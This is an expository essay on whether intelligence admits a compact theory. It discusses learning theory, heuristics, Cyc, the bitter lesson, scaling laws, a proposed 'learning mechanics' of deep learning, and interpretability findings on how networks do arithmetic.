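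Russell and Subramanian wanted a formal theory, but they shared some of Ngo's doubt about starting from idealised rationality and working down. They believed, but could not prove, that simple designs that compute the ideal answer slowly are poor starting points for designs that must answer in time. Logical induction only partly addresses this doubt. The traders are fast, but a reasoner they cannot exploit needs far more computing power than they have. The theory therefore covers uncertainty about unfinished calculations but not how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

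### What learning theory can promise

Kosoy regards computational learning theory as evidence that a general theory of intelligence is possible. This branch of mathematics studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. In one of its basic results, a learner has a list of N hypotheses and picks one that fits all the examples so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, this hypothesis will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases if the number of examples is at least

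(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m independent examples, so the probability that any such hypothesis among N fits them all is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. If the hypotheses are all those that can be written in 100 bits, 1,479 examples are enough to be 99% sure that one that fits them all has an error rate of at most 5%. This holds for any subject matter, provided that new cases come from the same source as the examples.

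Ngo accepted that computational learning theory supports Kosoy's side. But he thought it was an open question how useful the theory would be for smarter systems, since to his knowledge it had not played an important role in the success of deep learning. Under the formula above, a network with a million 32-bit weights would need more than 400 million examples for the same guarantee, but such networks often learn well from far fewer. Kosoy answered that theory has played some role, though a minor one, since some deep learning methods adapt older algorithms with theoretical guarantees. She attributed the gap between theory and practice to the youth of the field and noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics.

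Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about 282 million but is harder to describe, and later methods that are even faster for enormous grids are much more complicated. Good algorithms for intelligence might also be complicated.

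Kosoy thought there might be a best or nearly best algorithm that people can understand, or an endless series of better and more complicated algorithms, each very hard to find. She expected that even in the second case, a theory could define intelligence and predict how it depends on an algorithm's length and running time. That would be a compact theory of the limits on intelligent programs, although it wouldn't provide a compact description of any good one.

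She also argued that rationality is even more fundamental than physics, because people need it to find the correct theory of physics, and so she expected its theory to be simple. Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, though mathematics is far more complicated than the game. He seems right that something can be indispensable for understanding a subject without being simple.

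In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged equally over all possible worlds, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. Such "no free lunch" theorems may seem to rule out any general theory of learning. Suppose someone has seen a lamp lit on nine evenings and has to predict the tenth. Two ten-evening histories begin that way, one ending with the lamp lit and the other with it dark. If both count equally, predicting "lit" is no better than predicting "dark".

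But giving every possible world equal weight in the average is a strong assumption. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of object and 2^1,048,576 ways to sort them into two classes. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these can be described in 1,000 bits or less. Worlds with much regularity therefore have almost no effect on the average, and nearly all the others are noise, in which nobody could learn anything. The theorem shows that a theory of learning needs some assumption about the environment, but that assumption can be as short as "similar things usually behave similarly".

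### A toolbox of heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that a single principle of optimisation explains how people think. In his account, the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of separate heuristics, each suited to certain environments. In one heuristic, take-the-best, a person judging which of two German cities is larger considers cues such as whether each city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. The person checks the cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, bases the answer on the first cue on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest.

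In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues, on 20 real data sets. On the data used to fit both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7.

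A heuristic can outperform a more complex method even when computation is unlimited, which is a problem for the view that people use heuristics only to save effort. The general explanation is that a method with many adjustable weights will fit some chance patterns in a small sample as if they were regularities, and a simpler method has less opportunity to do so. Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found in *Learning From Small Samples* that a few examples are enough for substantial progress in learning three families of simple heuristics, including the one that contains take-the-best. There may therefore be a compact explanation of why simple heuristics work, even if the toolbox contains many of them.

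Gigerenzer also objects that finding the best decision under constraints can take even more calculation than finding the best one without them. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this objection, as Russell and Subramanian do, because the person who uses a heuristic need not have found it. Lieder and Griffiths complain in turn that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

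Their strongest evidence that a principle can help comes from a computer method that searches for the best heuristic for a given task. In the task they studied, people chose between bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them. For low stakes, when one outcome was much more probable than the others, the method found a heuristic that psychologists had not described before. It looks up what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people do use this heuristic, specifically on the problems for which it is bounded-optimal, which a list of known heuristics would not have predicted.

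### Fitting behaviour and predicting it

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models of the mind "just-so stories". They argued that a modeller can change the starting probabilities, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis and the value of each outcome until almost any behaviour looks optimal. Resource rationality also lets the modeller adjust which operations the brain can perform and the resources each one uses. When a model's predictions fail, the method's last step is to revise such assumptions and try again. *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* (Crupi and Calzavarini, 2023) quotes a warning from Lieder and Griffiths themselves that modellers could end up fitting genuinely irrational behaviour by making wrong assumptions.

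Crupi and Calzavarini distinguish between accommodating a result and predicting it. For example, the probabilistic account of Wason's card task reproduces the order in which people choose the cards by assuming that the properties in the rule are rare. If researchers adopted this assumption because it produces the right order, the match is weak support for the account. The later experiments that made the properties common are a better test.

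*The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014) answers that critics confuse flexible models with vague ones. A flexible model still makes specific predictions once someone fixes its settings. John Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into new categories has an adjustable setting, but rival models have outperformed it, which could not happen if it fitted everything. Other models have nothing to adjust. In a study by Adam Harris and Hahn, for example, participants used unreliable witnesses' reports to judge where a body lay, and the task fixed the starting probabilities.

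Hahn's examples refute the claim that all such models are unfalsifiable. The complaint has more force against resource rationality, because many of the costs are mental. In some experiments, people earn points for judging which way most of a cloud of dots is moving. Researchers can calculate how long people should watch to earn the most points per second, and people watch for longer than that. The theory is therefore testable, because its prediction failed. A modeller could rescue it by supposing that people dislike being wrong more than the points imply, but this would be convincing only if the same dislike also explained something else.

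Crupi and Calzavarini also reject the idea that all human errors reflect the best use of limited resources. They cite Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who argue that computational limits do not fully explain human cognitive limitations. But an error can have a formal theory even if it isn't rational. Crupi and others have proposed that people who commit the conjunction fallacy are responding to how much the evidence raises a description's probability, not to how probable the description is. Linda probably owns black shoes, but her interest in social justice barely raises the probability that she does. The account predicts that fewer people will commit the fallacy with "bank teller who owns black shoes" than with "feminist bank teller", and experiments have confirmed this.

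### The length of the inputs

Bounded optimality and resource rationality can each be defined in one line, but each definition refers to a machine, an environment, and a standard for what counts as a good result. In the chess example, the environment includes human grandmasters, and a full description of how they play would be far longer than the rules of chess and the definition of bounded optimality combined.

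A theory can be compact even if it needs long inputs. Newton's law of gravitation is short, even though an astronomer has to list the masses, positions and velocities of the planets to use it. She can measure these separately, and with a few dozen numbers she can predict the planets' motions for centuries. Some resource-rational models come close to this standard. An experimenter can set the payoffs and time limits, estimate how long a mental step takes, and work out how people should behave when any of these change.

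Everyday reasoning is much harder to treat this way. The inputs would include the brain's operations, the person's values and the regularities of the physical and social world, and describing those regularities would mean writing down much of what the person knows. Without that long description, the principle would still imply that people use shortcuts and usually think longer when more is at stake, but it would not predict which shortcuts they use.

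Even with a complete description, someone would have to find the best program. For the 8-megabyte chess computer, that could mean comparing more programs than anyone could ever test. Ngo doesn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory because nobody can work out most of its consequences, and the same objection applies here. Evolution and learning can search for good programs without anyone describing the environment first, because the environment supplies the examples.

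## Short learning procedures and the complexity of what they learn

A compact theory of intelligence could therefore describe how a mind learns and leave out what it knows. Some AI researchers have tried to write down what an intelligent system should know, while others have written only a procedure for learning it.

### Common sense written by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a program the everyday knowledge that books leave out because their readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

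*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found common-sense facts by reading ordinary texts and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader to know them. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it must refer to the barn. A reader therefore needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff would generalise the first fact to "animals have heads", write it in a logical language and check it against what Cyc already contained.

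Suppose a mother sees her daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the mother is smiling. It can use rules of thumb such as "people love their children", "a first step is an accomplishment" and "happy people smile". Cyc assumes that the mother is not smiling and derives a contradiction. Each inference is valid, but the rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Exceptions can override a rule, and other exceptions can override those.

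According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about eight minutes and $7 per assertion. Lenat meant for only part of Cyc's knowledge to be written by hand. He predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and by running its own experiments, but this never happened.

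Reasoning from so many assertions was also very slow. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle use any of them, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team eventually turned it off. By 2023 Cyc had over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of deductions, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. The team had once assumed that a single logical language would be enough to represent and reason about everything, but it ended up with a large collection of special methods.

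Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies. But Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that chatbots were better at conversation. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and said the company's secrecy had made matters worse.

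One disappointing project can't prove that common sense has no short description. But Cyc's staff looked for generalisations, and some that they found were very powerful. Cyc would have needed on the order of 100 million rules to record separately that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. The staff replaced these with the biologists' classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. If a few dozen rules like this covered most of common sense, the staff should have found them in forty years of looking.

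### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperform programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Researchers often build in that understanding, and it helps at first. Sutton named two such general methods, search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton described similar episodes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

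Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thought researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He therefore accepted something like the second premise, that informal reasoning has no compact theory, as a claim about what a mind contains, but he didn't extend it to how a mind learns.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity still played a part. People had designed the networks that succeeded in computer vision, and had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. This assumption greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. A network that connects each of 1,024 pixels to each of 1,024 outputs needs over a million weights, but it needs only nine if each output depends on a 3 × 3 patch and all patches share the same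 weights.

Brooks was right that learning procedures contain human knowledge, but this piece of knowledge takes one sentence to state, so a compact theory of learning could include it. In 2020, researchers at Google also found that a network without this assumption could match or beat the specialised ones if it first trained on hundreds of millions of images, which is the pattern Sutton described.

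Sutton has doubts about whether large language models are an example of the bitter lesson, though they look like the clearest one. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that these models take in a huge amount of human knowledge through their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The bitter lesson is a historical generalisation about which methods work, and it doesn't explain their success.

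### How short the recipes are

Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training language models, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. One defines the network and the other trains it. Together they can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, in about four days on eight graphics processors.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar comparison for brains in 2019. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each. Specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

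| | Size of the recipe | Size of the result | Result ÷ recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT and the smallest GPT-2 | About 30 kilobytes | 124 million weights, or about 500 megabytes | About 17,000 |
| Human genome and brain | About 750 megabytes | 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 460 terabytes | About 600,000 |

Both ratios leave a lot out. The 600 lines of nanoGPT call on a software library thousands of times longer, but this omission matters little because the library exists mostly to make training fast. In 2026 Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains a tiny language model in plain Python without any such library.

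The training data matter much more. The GPT-2 reproduction learns from about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up about 18 gigabytes, 36 times the size of the weights. Reproducing the model requires this text as well as the program, whereas AlphaZero generated its own games. Reddit users had also selected the text by linking to and upvoting the web pages it came from. Commercial models need still more inputs, including filtered data, human ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions for reinforcement learning.

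The genome leaves things out too. It does nothing without a living cell, which comes from another cell rather than from the genome alone. A person also learns mathematics, recipes and laws that their culture took thousands of years to accumulate. And 750 megabytes is short only compared with a brain. Printed at 3,000 letters a page, the genome would fill a million pages. Even if only a tenth of it does anything, those 100,000 pages are far too long for a compact theory.

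Zador argued that much of animal behaviour comes from innate wiring that evolution discovered, and did not conclude that the genome encodes a clever general learning procedure. He pointed out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. On this account, the genome must contain rules for wiring, such as "connect this type of cell to that type", instead of a list of connections. In 2024 he and his colleagues compressed several artificial networks by orders of magnitude in a similar way. Some of the unpacked networks performed almost as well as the originals without further training.

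Human language learning also suggests that the starting point matters. A child may encounter about 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation. Still, a theory of how people learn may have to describe a good deal of innate structure as well as the learning rule, even if natural selection, which produced that structure, has a compact theory.

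### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known quantitative regularities in deep learning are scaling laws, which relate a network's average error to its size and the amount of data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. L, the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The first term is the part of the loss that more weights or data would not remove. The others shrink as the model and its training data grow.

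DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. For a similar amount of computation, it could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

- **Gopher:** L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- **The smaller model:** L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

So the smaller model should win. DeepMind built it, called it Chinchilla, and found that it did better than Gopher on most tests.

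The formula's constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper's graphs and got noticeably different constants. Their version still favours Chinchilla, but by about half as much. Researchers have also used scaling laws to predict results successfully in advance. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

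Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not which abilities it will have. Lowering the loss from 1.99 to 1.94 raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Nobody could infer from this that Chinchilla would score about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

Abilities can also appear more suddenly than the loss falls. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has to get every one right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from such all-or-nothing scoring. That explains the shape of some curves, but it doesn't let anyone predict whether a model will learn to translate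 Welsh or write working code.

A scaling law is short and checkable, but it yields only one number for each model. Researchers also have to measure its constants because they can't yet derive them from anything more basic.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a more basic theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would derive quantitative predictions about training, internal representations and performance from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They point out that all of these are observable, that researchers can record every weight at every step, and that the system is hard to understand because it is complex.

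They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks often become easier to analyse as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Simple empirical laws describe some aggregate measurements, as scaling laws do.
4. Researchers increasingly understand the settings that control training, such as the size of each step.
5. Different networks often learn similar things.

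The first exactly solvable case they discuss is the deep linear network. An ordinary network alternates multiplication by weights with a nonlinear operation. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear operation, so it can only compute linear functions of its input, but its learning dynamics are still interesting.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. Suppose the right answer is sx, so training should bring the product ab to s. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the average error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent in very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab changes at the rate

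2p(s − p)

When p is tiny, it grows slowly. It then speeds up, and it slows down again as it approaches s.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a large linear network, under certain assumptions about its inputs and initial weights, behaves like many copies of this equation. Each copy governs one pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, and s is the strength of the pattern. Suppose that one pattern has strength 3, another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. The network then learns them at these rates:

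| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one. With a single layer, the weight would change at the rate s − w, and the network would have learned the same fraction of each pattern at any time. Learning in stages therefore comes from having more than one layer. Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli later used this result to explain why a network that learns facts about living things separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Children also seem to learn broad distinctions first.

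Theories of similarity and categories take the relevant features as given. Work on infinitely wide neural networks has begun to explain mathematically how a system finds those features, although researchers can so far solve only very simplified cases. With one way of scaling the initial weights, a wide network is "lazy", meaning that its weights barely change and it learns by combining the features it started with. With another scaling, it is "rich" and develops new features. If the right answer depends on only a few directions in the input, a rich network learns to amplify those directions.

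Another regularity concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. A training step of size η then multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. When every training step uses all the data, the sharpness typically rises until it is near 2/η and then stays there. With a step size of 0.01, it levels off around 200. Researchers can now explain quite well why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises.

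The best step size for training a network normally changes with the network's width. A theory of infinitely wide networks specifies how to rescale the weights and steps so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Engineers already use this result to tune training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also seem to become more like those of vision models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

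### Replies to the sceptics, and their answers

Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that decades of theory have produced little by arguing that deep learning only recently became successful enough to provide rich phenomena to explain, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They agree that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful before then. They disagree with people who think that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They compare their own work to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and think that all three are necessary. They also doubt that AI will make their work pointless by developing the theory alone.

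Proponents of learning mechanics do not want to describe everything, just as nobody wants a map as large as the world. They also admit that "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". Their example is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and distinguishes dogs from cats. People invented deep learning because they couldn't write such functions. The proponents therefore expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

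This admission agrees with much of what Ngo claimed about vague concepts. Even the optimists do not expect a short formula for everyday categories such as "dog" and "cat", though they do expect a theory of how networks learn to recognise them.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, the field has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. The transfer of settings from small to large models is an exception, but simple heuristic arguments can also produce it. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm any particular network has learned, so even if it succeeded, it would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

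*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the area, is more sympathetic. It observes that physicists usually discovered special cases before the fundamental laws, whereas in deep learning people already know the fundamental laws because they wrote them. It also says that predicting the exponents in scaling laws would be a good test of a theory, because each exponent is a single number that reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. A theory that predicted one would probably have the right concepts. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

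The reviewer's complaint about usefulness is separate from whether a compact theory exists, but the complaint about breadth is more relevant. A theory of training that can't describe what a network has learned could still be a compact theory of the learning procedure, but calling it a theory of deep learning would overstate its scope.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

A very general theory of learning would be possible if neural networks favoured simple explanations of their data, roughly as Solomonoff's ideal reasoner does. There is some good evidence that they do. In many experiments, networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones, and researchers can prove something similar for deep linear networks.

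Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2019 that the preference for simple functions exists even before training. They studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. When the weights were set at random, some simple functions appeared again and again. If all functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost never have appeared twice.

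Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that the bias depends on components of the network, such as the type of nonlinear operation, and that one can build networks biased toward functions of almost any complexity. Popular architectures may be biased toward simple functions partly because engineers kept the designs that worked.

Being simple for a network to learn also differs from having a short description. The parity function computes whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and a program for it takes one line. But if only some unknown subset of the digits counts, parity is extremely hard for networks to learn by gradient descent. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reported in 2017 that training made no visible progress with around 30 digits. Changing any one of the relevant digits reverses the answer, so a nearly correct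 guess about which digits count does no better than a random one, and training has no information about how to improve the guess.

A preference for simplicity can also lead to mistakes. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. In training, the digit and the vehicle always matched, so either was enough to classify the picture. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to chance, even though every picture could still be classified correctly from the vehicle.

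Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether networks minimise some precise measure of complexity and, if so, which one. The evidence suggests that the networks people use tend to learn certain kinds of simple function, but it does not yet support a general law.

### A theory of the data

Even a perfect law of simplicity would only partly explain why learning succeeds. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ten categories, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The networks learned both sets of labels essentially perfectly. On new pictures, one network trained on the correct labels was right more than 85% of the time, while networks trained on random labels could do no better than the 10% expected by chance. The architecture and learning rule were the same, so the difference came from the data.

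The main objection to a compact theory of intelligence that describes only the learning procedure is that, if the procedure succeeds because it suits the structure of the world, the theory must also describe that structure. A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* argued that the theory of training is already fairly impressive, and that its failure to explain much about large language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The reviewer replied that learning can't depend on data alone, because a rock learns nothing however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues think that theories of training and data are both necessary, and include a theory of data in their project.

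Some general facts about data are known, and they are short. By Zipf's law, the nth most common word in a text appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. Images, sounds and text all seem to have parts made of smaller parts. Another proposal, the single-index model, assumes that an output depends on only one direction in the input:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where g is some nonlinear function. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* calls this the closest thing to a theory of data its author knows of, but has yet to find such a theory satisfying.

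A model by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) shows how facts about data could explain a scaling law. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34. A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. The error from the skills it lacks is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.34. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of weights, this gives the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, and doubling the weights removes about 21% of this part of the error. Because there are so many skills, the average error falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill abruptly.

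I chose 1.34 here to reproduce the measured exponent, so the match is not evidence for the model.

A real test would measure how often text requires each skill and derive the exponent from those frequencies. The model also doesn't specify what the skills are. A list of them, with their frequencies, would let researchers predict which abilities a larger network should gain next, but it might be as long as Cyc's list of assertions.

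The same commenter gave an example to show how far away such a theory is. Writing code in Ruby is obviously more like writing it in Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled method for working that out in advance given only a way to score attempts at each task. Hampton's point that similarity is unconstrained until someone says in what respects things are similar applies to tasks as much as to whales and fish.

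Simon and colleagues are hopeful because networks often seem to learn from a small set of statistics of their data. If a few such statistics can predict what a network will learn from human writing, a compact theory could cover much of what a mind contains as well as how it learns. If the prediction requires millions of separate facts about things like horses and barns, the compact theory will cover only the learning procedure.

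## What trained networks have learned: rules or heuristics

Trained networks are a second case of intelligence, and researchers can examine them much more closely than brains. They can record every number a network computes, change any of those numbers and run the network again. This lets them check whether the network has learned a long list of separate tricks, as we would expect from the second premise, or something with a shorter description. Arithmetic is a good place to start because its rules are well known, so researchers can look for them inside the network.

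### Subtraction by heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". All four are transformers, the standard design for language models, and process text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and then thousands of neurons transform it. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation.

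To find out which parts of a model do the arithmetic, they used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activations of one part with the recorded ones.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right answer, 158, falls and how much the probability of 38 rises.

If the part has nothing to do with arithmetic, the answer hardly changes. Repeating the test for every part reveals a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion weights, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the minus sign together at the end of the problem, and neurons in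 the second half of the network produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, are needed.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer contains a certain digit or leaves a certain remainder. None of them singles out 158, but several together can. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third, so it gets the highest total score.

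Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The network still got many of these sums right, partly because other heuristics favoured the right answer.

The 91% figure may overstate how neatly the neurons fit the heuristics. A neuron counted as a match if the heuristic covered 60% of the sums the neuron contributed to most, and the researchers tested each neuron against many ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories.

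The 8-billion-weight model got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but they raised the right answer's score by less, so a shortage of relevant heuristics doesn't explain its mistakes. The general method can be described in one sentence, but predicting which subtractions the model will get wrong might require the details of 3,200 neurons. This is roughly what a defender of the second premise would expect.

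### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found something very different in a small one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour turns the hand by 30°, so 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

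cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. On the ordinary clock, 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. The network gets around this by using several hands that turn at different speeds. Suppose we add a fast hand that turns 150° an hour:

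| Possible answer | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 hours, a single hand would give a lead of less than 0.002. The network used hands turning at five speeds. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five speeds from the network's calculations, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the other speeds instead, it did slightly better than before.

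The network has over 200,000 weights, but a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. This sum is a compact theory of what the network learned, not just of how it was trained.

Networks that learn to multiply in the same kind of arithmetic seemed messier, because they appeared to use nearly every possible speed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers had analysed them. For any prime number, the powers of some suitable number leave every remainder except 0, so remainders can be multiplied by adding exponents. If the prime is 7, for example, 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 and 3⁵ leaves 5. The remainders repeat every six powers, so the exponent 4 + 5 = 9 counts as 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6, as does 4 × 5 = 20. With the numbers arranged by exponent, a few speeds are enough to describe the network, and its method is again the clock.

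This fits the intuition of Taylor's colleagues at MIRI that something can look messy and still follow simple principles. But mathematicians already had a short theory of this kind of multiplication. Nobody knows of a short theory of "furniture" or "fair", so there may be no better arrangement to find for those concepts.

### Circles in large language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for clocks in three language models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 27 and 57 are in the same place because both end in 7.

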